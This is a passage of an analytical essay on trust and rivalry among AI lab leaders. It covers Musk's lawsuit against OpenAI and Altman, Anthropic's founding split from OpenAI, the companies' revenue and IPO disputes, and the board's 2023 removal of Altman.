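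*Unjust enrichment* means keeping a benefit gained at someone else's expense when it would be unfair to keep it. The usual remedy is to make the person who gained return the benefit. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had been unjustly enriched as OpenAI's value soared.

Musk first tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring before any trial, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in early 2025. She wrote, in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", and she noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She still offered him an early trial because she thought the public interest was strong enough to justify one.

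Also in 2025, a group of investors assembled by Musk bid $97 billion, unsuccessfully, for the assets of the OpenAI nonprofit. The bid could still be useful to Musk because it put a public price on what the nonprofit might give up in OpenAI's planned restructuring. It also put him in an odd position, since he was asking a court to protect a charity from commercial interests while offering to buy it with commercial partners.

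OpenAI countersued in April 2025, alleging that Musk was using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. That month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in support of Musk's case, and their filing described Altman as "a person of low integrity". California's attorney general, who has the power to police charities, gave OpenAI some support the same month by declining to join the lawsuit.

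In October 2025, OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Its lawyers argued that Musk had no right to sue, partly because his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries, that he had no trust to enforce, and that he had sued too late. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reported her refusal on 15 January 2026. She thought Brockman's notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive. Altman responded in a post that he looked forward to getting Musk under oath, which he called "Christmas in April" (Gairola, 2026, *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*).

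Three days before jury selection, Musk dropped his fraud claims. According to Fortune (2026), this left two of the 26 claims for trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A third, accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust, depended on the charitable trust claim. Musk still wanted as much as $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, OpenAI's return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

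When Musk dropped his fraud claim, he gave up the only one that would have required the jury to decide directly whether his former partners had deceived him. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that somebody knowingly told him something false. For his charitable trust claim, he had to prove that his gifts came with conditions and that OpenAI broke them, which it could have done without anyone lying.

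### Testimony about character

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Despite all that testimony, the trial became a dispute over character. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that no decisive document had emerged after two weeks, and quoted Gonzalez Rogers's remark that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

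Musk summed up his case as "it's not OK to steal a charity", as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Before the trial, he had said that he began to suspect in 2017 that his partners were swindling him, but kept giving after they reassured him. He complained that the questions from OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, were designed to trick him. He also conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, and called this general practice among AI companies.

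Altman described a different betrayal, saying he had once thought very highly of Musk, but that Musk had then "abandoned us", failed to keep his promises and left the company in a very difficult place. He had worried about Musk's attempts to gain more control, because OpenAI was meant to prevent any one person from controlling AGI. Both men had wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive.

Musk's claim that his partners were keeping their plans from him is compatible with Altman's claim that Musk left when he didn't get control.

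Testimony from other witnesses helped both sides. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority and that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

The last day of testimony began with a trophy shaped like a golden donkey's backside. Years earlier, Joshua Achiam, then an intern, had challenged Musk over safety at a company meeting, and Musk had called him a "jackass". According to The Mendocino Voice, Achiam had warned that a race for AGI could be unsafe. Amodei, who then led a safety team at OpenAI, helped give him the trophy. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reports that Musk's lawyer called the trophy irrelevant and that Gonzalez Rogers admitted a photograph of it. The episode is some evidence against Musk's claim to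 have been the cautious one, but losing his temper once is weak evidence of how he would behave in an agreement.

Most of this testimony is poor evidence about who can be trusted, because the witnesses had lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and years to settle on a version of events. The messages from 2017 are better evidence, since their writers were not preparing for a trial. The clearest sign of deception in those messages comes from Brockman rather than from Musk or Altman.

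### A verdict on timing

The nine-person jury that decided the case was advisory. Musk's claims fell under equity, a branch of law in which a judge rather than a jury decides what fairness requires. The judge may ask a jury for its opinion but is free to ignore it. Gonzalez Rogers had said she would accept the verdict, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

On 18 May the jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft.

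The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, was three years for Musk's charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that a founder so close to the company should have known much sooner.

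The verdict form put the deadline first. According to Mondaq, jurors who found that a claim was filed too late did not have to answer any other questions about it. Their verdict therefore did not address whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI broke it or whether anyone had gained unjustly. James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told The Mendocino Voice that the case "ended on a calendar". The outcome does not show whether the claims would have succeeded if they had been filed in time.

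Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Savitt told reporters that the jury had confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that the only question was when. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf, although four months earlier she had rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep his case from reaching a jury.

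Musk's distrust had become a legal problem for him, because the earlier he had concluded that his partners were deceiving him, the more likely it was that he had sued too late. To win, he had to argue that he suspected a swindle in 2017 but was then sincerely reassured for about six years.

### The cases still in court

Musk said he would appeal, but a losing party in American federal court must usually wait until the judge has decided every claim, and Gonzalez Rogers had set many of Musk's aside for later. The day after the verdict, his lawyers asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once. As of 10 August 2026, when Mondaq's account of the case ends, she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed an appeal. An appeal may be difficult even if she agrees. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman,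 2026) reports that she said after the verdict that whether he sued in time was a question of fact, and that the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

The claims Gonzalez Rogers had set aside are mostly about competition. Musk and SpaceXAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding competitors and by giving each other exclusive rights to technology and computing power. In June she doubted these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, but she thought the lawyers had not argued the point properly and asked for further argument. OpenAI's counterclaims, whose main accusations Musk and SpaceXAI denied in August, are also pending.

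On 1 July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge from Alabama. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that each side must send people with full authority to settle. The talks are confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether they took place and whether they resolved the dispute. If the talks fail, he is to become a special master, an official who helps the judge manage the rest of the case.

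The other large case is in Texas. In August 2025 xAI and Musk's social media company, X Corp, sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. They said the deal shut out other chatbots, such as xAI's Grok. Apple has always said it was not exclusive.

Apple left the antitrust case on 14 September 2026 after a confidential settlement. Musk's companies told the court at the same time that they were keeping all their claims against OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*. The court then refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

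OpenAI has also asked for judgment without a trial in this case, arguing that its place on the iPhone is not exclusive. Musk's companies answered in October that this was a factual dispute for a jury (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). On 17 November Judge Mark Pittman moved the trial to 15 March 2027 and told both sides to expect three or four days at most (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*). SpaceXAI is now named in the case as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

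| Dispute | Who is suing | Main accusation | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding mission (California) | Musk | OpenAI broke a charitable trust, and its leaders gained unjustly | Dismissed as too late in May 2026; request for an early appealable judgment undecided in August |
| Competition claims (California) | Musk and SpaceXAI | OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals | Pending, with a mediator |
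| Counterclaims (California) | OpenAI | Musk competed unfairly and interfered with its business | Pending, with a mediator |
| ChatGPT on the iPhone (Texas) | X Corp and SpaceXAI | The deal between Apple and OpenAI shut out other chatbots | Apple has settled; trial against OpenAI on 15 March 2027 |

A further suit, over trade secrets, has failed twice in the lower court and is on appeal.

### What litigation does to cooperation

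Lawsuits can make cooperation harder even between people who would otherwise be willing, partly because of discovery, the stage of a case in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Strangers now quote the notes Brockman wrote for himself. Rubinowitz observed that OpenAI won the case, but the worst evidence about its governance is now permanently public. An executive who has watched this happen will presumably be more careful about what he writes down, but a safety agreement between labs would need executives to write frankly to each other about the weaknesses of their own models.

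Offers to settle can also become public. Two days before the trial, Musk messaged Brockman to ask whether OpenAI was interested in settling. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. According to OpenAI's filing, Musk answered that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers tried to show the messages to the jury as evidence of Musk's motives. Gonzalez Rogers refused because they should have raised the matter while Musk was testifying, but by then the messages were in a public filing and in the news. Gold's report contains no response from Musk's lawyer. Anyone considering another approach now has good reason to leave it to lawyers, who can agree on confidentiality first. Informal contact between leaders becomes risky, even when it might quickly clear up a misunderstanding.

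Both sides also have a financial interest in making the other look untrustworthy. If jurors had believed that Altman lies, Musk might have won many billions for OpenAI's charity and removed the head of a competitor. If they believed that Musk sues to hurt competitors, OpenAI could keep its structure and perhaps win its counterclaims. The harshest statements in this feud are therefore a bad guide to what either man privately expects of the other. They can still do harm, because other labs, governments and employees hear them, and because a leader who has called his rival a thief for two years will find it embarrassing to announce that he now relies on that rival's word.

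The competition claims also complicate any pact among labs to delay their most capable models. SpaceXAI is accusing OpenAI of making deals that restrict competition, and such a pact would restrict it too, though for a better reason. SpaceXAI's lawyers might find it awkward to explain why the deals are illegal but the pact is admirable. Any two companies in such a case would have this problem, even if their leaders had never met.

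The mediation, however, forces the two sides to talk in confidence before a neutral third party, which they might never have arranged for themselves. A court could enforce a settlement, so neither man would need to trust the other very much to sign one. The deal with Apple shows that Musk's companies can settle with a company they have accused of anticompetitive conduct. But Musk has a commercial reason to make peace with Apple, which controls the phones and the app store through which he reaches many of his customers. OpenAI sells a product that competes with his, so the feud with Altman may not be the only obstacle to a settlement there.

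The vagueness of the original deal also contributed to the quarrel. The founders never wrote down, in terms a court could easily apply, whether OpenAI had to stay a nonprofit, what it had to publish or what Musk would get if it changed. When OpenAI came to need capital, each of them could sincerely believe that somebody else had broken the deal. An agreement this vague might have led to a lawsuit even between old friends.

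Despite the lawsuits, Musk and Altman both publicly supported pacing in September 2026, the month Musk's companies settled with Apple but kept their claims against OpenAI. Their support is evidence that people can sue each other and still want the same policy. It is weaker evidence that they could carry one out together, because stating support did not require either man to give up a legal claim, delay a model or rely on the other's promise.

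## Anthropic's split from OpenAI and the rivalry that followed

The call to slow down that Musk and Altman endorsed in September 2026 came from Dario Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI for more than four years before he left to compete with it. Far fewer documents are public about his departure than about Musk's. The fullest account is Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026 that Mint also carried. Hagey does not name her sources, who are current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so readers usually can't tell which camp a story came from.

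### Inside OpenAI, 2016 to 2020

In early 2016 Amodei was a researcher at Google and shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's philanthropy promoted effective altruism, a movement that was early to take the dangers of AI seriously. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited. One day he argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first.

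Brockman concluded that the two of them did not want the public to know, and later came to see the exchange as evidence of a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public figures on how AI will affect society. Either Amodei changed his mind, or he had only meant that others should be told before the public and Brockman misunderstood him.

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. In 2017 Musk, then its main funder, had Brockman and Sutskever make a spreadsheet listing every employee and their important contributions. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

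That autumn, an adviser whom Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab could coordinate the other AI companies, and eventually bring them and the American government into something like an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman thought OpenAI could use the idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. Amodei asked which governments, and Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei regarded selling AGI to Russia and China as close to treason and considered quitting. By Hagey's account, OpenAI discussed the sale only briefly, and she doesn't report that it approached any other company about the adviser's original plan. Even so, the adviser proposed an agreement among the labs nine years before their leaders called for one in public.

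After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then heard from Brockman that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted. They are literally compatible, since someone can have the power to dismiss the boss without running anything day to day, but whoever has that power is in charge in the sense that presumably mattered to Amodei. This is a much clearer case of personal distrust than Musk's fear of what Hassabis would do with AGI, because Amodei thought Altman had gone back on a promise to him. Altman has attributed criticism from colleagues to his tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. That would make him less of a schemer, but a partner who promises different things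 to different people to keep the peace is about as hard to rely on as one who does it to deceive them.

The next fight was over language models, the systems trained on text that became the GPT series. Brockman wanted to work on them. Dario Amodei, who was research director, wanted to keep him off the project, and Daniela Amodei, who led it with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman had lobbied for Brockman, but both men eventually gave way. Hagey's version of this fight does not mention safety.

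Amodei also thought he got too little credit. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's Charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than Amodei had, and he was angry to learn in 2018 that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Altman agreed to make Amodei vice president of research in November 2019, Altman wrote to the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed in return not to run down colleagues' projects that he had no faith in himself. This peace held for only a few months. Hagey quotes the email, so the account of this agreement doesn't rely on memory alone.

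Altman then summoned both Amodeis and accused them of plotting to get their colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and he said another executive had told him about the plot. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about, and he then denied having said it. Altman disputes this version and recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

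In March 2020 Altman asked his executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic procedures and get her way, and she rebutted him point by point. By the end of the year a group had formed around her brother, Dario Amodei, to start a new company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Weeks later, he, Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left.

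### Why they left

Anthropic's founders have always said they left OpenAI over safety. Notes that Amodei kept at OpenAI before the split give this some support. According to Tech Brew, they show that his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019 was the Charter's "stop and assist" promise, under which OpenAI might have to help another company. Notes made at the time are better evidence than recollections, but Amodei was a party to the quarrel when he wrote them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes two reporters who treat the claims in Amodei's and Sutskever's memos as unproven, describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

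Hagey accepts that safety contributed to the split but says power and credit did too. Her account of the last conversation at Amodei's house supports this, since both of his conditions were about whom he would work for and with. But his request to report to the board could also have come from concern about safety, if he thought his boss was careless and untruthful.

Amodei himself attributes the split to a difference of vision. *That awkward moment at AI Summit* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him saying on a podcast in 2024 that "it is incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". A memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI suggests what he meant. He distinguished market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI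 a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

These explanations lead to different expectations about later cooperation. If Amodei left mainly over power and credit, the split should have removed most of the problem. He no longer has to work with Brockman, and a safety standard that applies equally to both companies doesn't make either man the other's boss. Mergers and joint projects would still be hard, because somebody has to lead them. Many OpenAI employees were furious to learn that in November 2023 their board had briefly discussed a merger under Amodei, which fits this explanation.

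Companies with different visions should still be able to cooperate where those visions agree, and the difference gives neither side a reason to expect cheating. The difference should also fade if the companies become more alike, which in some ways they have. Both are public benefit corporations, sell chatbots and coding tools, and have courted stock market investors. Yet the hostility has increased, so a difference of vision probably explains the departure better than it explains the feud.

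Concern about safety is the most respectable motive for the split, but it may also do the most to discourage a slowdown. Someone who left OpenAI because he thought it was reckless will fear falling behind it more than falling behind a lab he considers careful. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a September 2026 commentary in the Financial Times, Murgia reports that each company believes it should be entrusted with powerful AI because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher told her that one motive was the "fear that the next guy will do it even worse". But the same belief should make Amodei keen on verifiable safety standards, since these would bind OpenAI.

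Altman's conflicting promises are also a reason to rely on checks. If Amodei concluded from them that Altman's word is unreliable, he should refuse informal understandings but could still accept terms that an outsider verifies. The two companies tested each other's models in 2025, so they can cooperate to some extent. But this was a narrow exchange that either side could stop, which is compatible with all of the explanations and does little to help choose among them.

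### The rumour before ChatGPT

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), carried by The Indian Express, contains the best-documented claim that this rivalry sped up a product release. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, according to four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

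Two weeks was enough because much of the work was already done. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on OpenAI's newest models, and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Compared with that date, the rumour brought the release forward by about three and a half months, but the date was only one option, and OpenAI might have moved faster or slower for other reasons.

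It is unclear how much the feud contributed to this. Altman would have had good commercial reasons to hurry even if the rumour had been about a company full of strangers. The first popular chatbot was likely to get the users and the publicity, and OpenAI had a nearly finished product to release. He also did not need to distrust Amodei to hurry, because Amodei had not promised to wait.

The shared history could still have made a difference in two ways. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, so Altman knew they could make a good chatbot and had reason to take a rumour seriously. He could have known the same about former colleagues he liked, so this effect doesn't depend on the feud. He may also have hated the thought of losing to Amodei in particular, which would be an effect of the feud. To distinguish that from ordinary competition, it would help to know how Altman reacted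 to a similar rumour about a lab he had no history with, but the four sources describe only this one case.

Later episodes suggest that a competitor's good product is usually enough to make a company change course. The Reuters report in The Indian Express also describes how ChatGPT upended the plans of the technology giants. Around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic improved Claude Code, its tool for writing software, and OpenAI responded by putting more resources into its own tool, Codex. Brockman gives the reason in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026), where he admits that OpenAI "wasn't even in the conversation" on coding agents. Companies copy a successful competitor whether or not they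 like its chief executive, so the feud probably accounts for a small part of those three and a half months.

Anthropic's experience may matter more for agreements. It trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own later account, held it back to do safety research. It released Claude a few months after ChatGPT and then took about three years to catch up, Reuters estimates. There was no agreement for OpenAI to break, but Anthropic had in effect lost ground by holding back while a competitor did not, which is payoff c in the trust model. A leader with that experience might sensibly want firmer guarantees before holding back again, whoever ran the other company.

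### Advertisements, a photograph and a theorem

During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. In one, a young man struggling with pull-ups asks a muscular stranger how to get a six-pack. The stranger answers like a chatbot, then starts selling him insoles. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

Altman replied that the advertisements had made him laugh, but he called them "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's advertising rules forbade what they showed. He added that advertising helps pay for free access, and claimed that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has users in the whole United States. Anthropic was right that advertisements were coming to ChatGPT, but Altman's complaint about how it portrayed them was fair. The campaign fitted a strategy that, according to Hagey, people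 inside Anthropic describe as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative". She also reports that Amodei has privately likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product.

In its Super Bowl campaign, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of advertising, a commitment it could not reverse without serious embarrassment. But it made that commitment to its customers, and OpenAI gained no assurance from it.

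On 19 February, at a summit in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the technology executives on stage joined hands and raised them. Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, did not hold each other's hand. The Indian Express reported that they hesitated for a few seconds and then raised their fists, while Hagey writes that they awkwardly touched elbows. The photograph has become the standard illustration of their feud. The executives had come on stage to sign a set of commitments to democratize AI, so both men apparently supported the same document, though its commitments were presumably easy to accept.

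In September the companies quarrelled over credit for work on a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI claimed a solution after spending millions of dollars and using about 10,000 AI agents. Murgia reports that a New York mathematician and his collaborator at Anthropic had been close to a solution themselves. The dispute resembles the old arguments about podcasts and slides, but on a larger scale. Like the photograph, it had no visible effect on a release, a price or an agreement.

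In 2026, Anthropic loosened a pledge to halt or withhold models if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. Murgia reports that it cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in promises made by one company alone. These stated reasons do not depend on Altman's character and would apply as long as any capable competitor kept developing models.

### The dispute over revenue

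Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to Claude to their own customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the fee as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps a hypothetical $20 fee, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $80, though either company would receive $80 after the fee.

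In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that the company considered Anthropic's revenue figures inflated. People familiar with her messages told Reuters that she was partly trying to reassure staff demoralized by Anthropic's rapid growth. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice. It regards itself as the "principal" in each sale, the party responsible to the customer, and the cloud companies as distribution channels. An accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) said that two companies with the same business could legitimately reach different answers.

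The dispute is partly about size. Late in the summer, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was above $65 billion, and OpenAI's was above $40 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method of counting revenue would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, suggests that the reduction could be larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that sales through the cloud companies made up 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. That increase alone is about 17% of the half-year's revenue, which was $16.3 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The 17% is a rough figure for the case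 least favourable to Anthropic, because some of the fees may have gone to partners other than the cloud companies or may not be the kind that OpenAI would subtract.

| Share of revenue subtracted | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Lead over OpenAI's $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None, as Anthropic reports it | $65 billion | $25 billion |
| 6% | $61.1 billion | $21.1 billion |
| 10% | $58.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
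| 17% | $54 billion | $14 billion |

OpenAI was therefore right that the method adds billions, and Anthropic was ahead under any of these assumptions. Neither company had to take the other's word for it, because securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its accounts. Others can use those accounts to check the figures, even if the executives still think each other dishonest. A safety agreement with similar disclosure rules would also require less trust, although the danger of an unreleased model is much harder to measure than fees are to count.

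### The race to go public

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. OpenAI followed a week later. Advisers had expected OpenAI to be first, and it had told some investors it was aiming for September. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, and some banks working for both put up internal barriers to stop leaks. According to three people familiar with the matter, Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon, and told her to work it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. In public, he said he didn't want to rush.

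Both companies had a good commercial reason to go public first. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the first frontier lab to list would set the pattern for how such companies report their finances. Given the dispute over revenue, this mattered a lot to both, as it would have to any two companies with different accounting methods.

OpenAI then dropped out of the race, or at least slowed down. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of June the company was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August Friar told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman said in early November that he thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027. Money and paperwork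 mattered more to the timing than the feud did. If Altman had most wanted to beat Amodei, he would have had to accept a lower price or a hastier listing, though he may have had no choice but to wait if Friar's doubts were justified.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its November listing, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives a first-day closing price of about $97. The $81.3 billion it raised is more than the $75 billion that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports for SpaceX's June listing, but less than the $86 billion reported by Hindustan Times. The higher SpaceX figure probably includes extra shares sold to the underwriters. Anthropic's total could reach $93.5 billion on that basis, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so its listing would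 be the largest ever on either count.

Two sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Both companies were seeking very large sums from investors interested in AI, so OpenAI would have had reason to secure commitments first even if the companies' leaders had been on good terms. OpenAI also cut the prices of its cheaper models, a form of competition that benefits customers. It said the cuts had increased usage and told investors that more were possible.

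If the founders' distrust of Altman is an obstacle to an agreement with OpenAI, going public has not removed it. Anthropic now has outside shareholders who want a return, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. Shareholders who disliked a pact with OpenAI could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the Amodeis and the other founders.

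The prospectus also contains a reason for caution unrelated to him. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that can improve AI. A company that believes this would want a slowdown to cover every serious competitor, including those whose leaders it has never quarrelled with.

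## The attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 and the companies that came out of it

Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he distrusted Altman. Three years later, OpenAI's board also distrusted Altman and tried to remove him. The attempt failed within a week, but during that week the board talked to Anthropic about a merger. Two of the people who had supplied the case against Altman later started their own companies.

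### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and director. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement included no examples. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman lost his place as chairman and then quit.

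Four directors remained: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On Sunday they named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive. Altman agreed to join Microsoft, and by Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 700 or more employees were threatening to quit, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he had wanted Altman and Brockman at Microsoft so that they would not start a competitor (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

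Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, as quoted in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). By Sutskever's account, when executives told the directors that losing the company would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent. OpenAI decided on 21 November to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

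The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out when the staff could all move to Microsoft. A board that tried to hold OpenAI to an unpopular slowdown might face the same problem, even if it had good relations with the other labs.

### Sutskever's evidence

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned him under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the released pages of the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His opportunity came when several directors left.

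The independent directors asked Ilya Sutskever for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email in case it leaked, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

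Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked several of the claims with the people involved.

| Allegation in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Did he check? |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what an OpenAI colleague, Brad Lightcap, had told her | He did not ask Lightcap |
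| Altman lied to Murati about a colleague's view of OpenAI's safety review board | Murati's screenshots | He did not ask the colleague, Jason Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticized him | Murati's material | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and a researcher named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | He was there |

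The last allegation is the strongest because Sutskever had seen the behaviour himself, and it resembles Amodei's earlier complaint that Altman had made conflicting promises about who would be in charge. But Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions for staying were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. In the memo he also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

Murati's testimony supports the memo but is hardly independent of it. She said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other, and that he was still telling people what they wanted to hear after his return. But she had wanted him back because the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Toner and McCauley add evidence that did not come through Murati. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from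 screenshots on Twitter, and Field and Lopatto reported that the directors also objected to Altman's lack of candour about his interests in an OpenAI start-up fund. Piedmont Exedra quoted McCauley as saying that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

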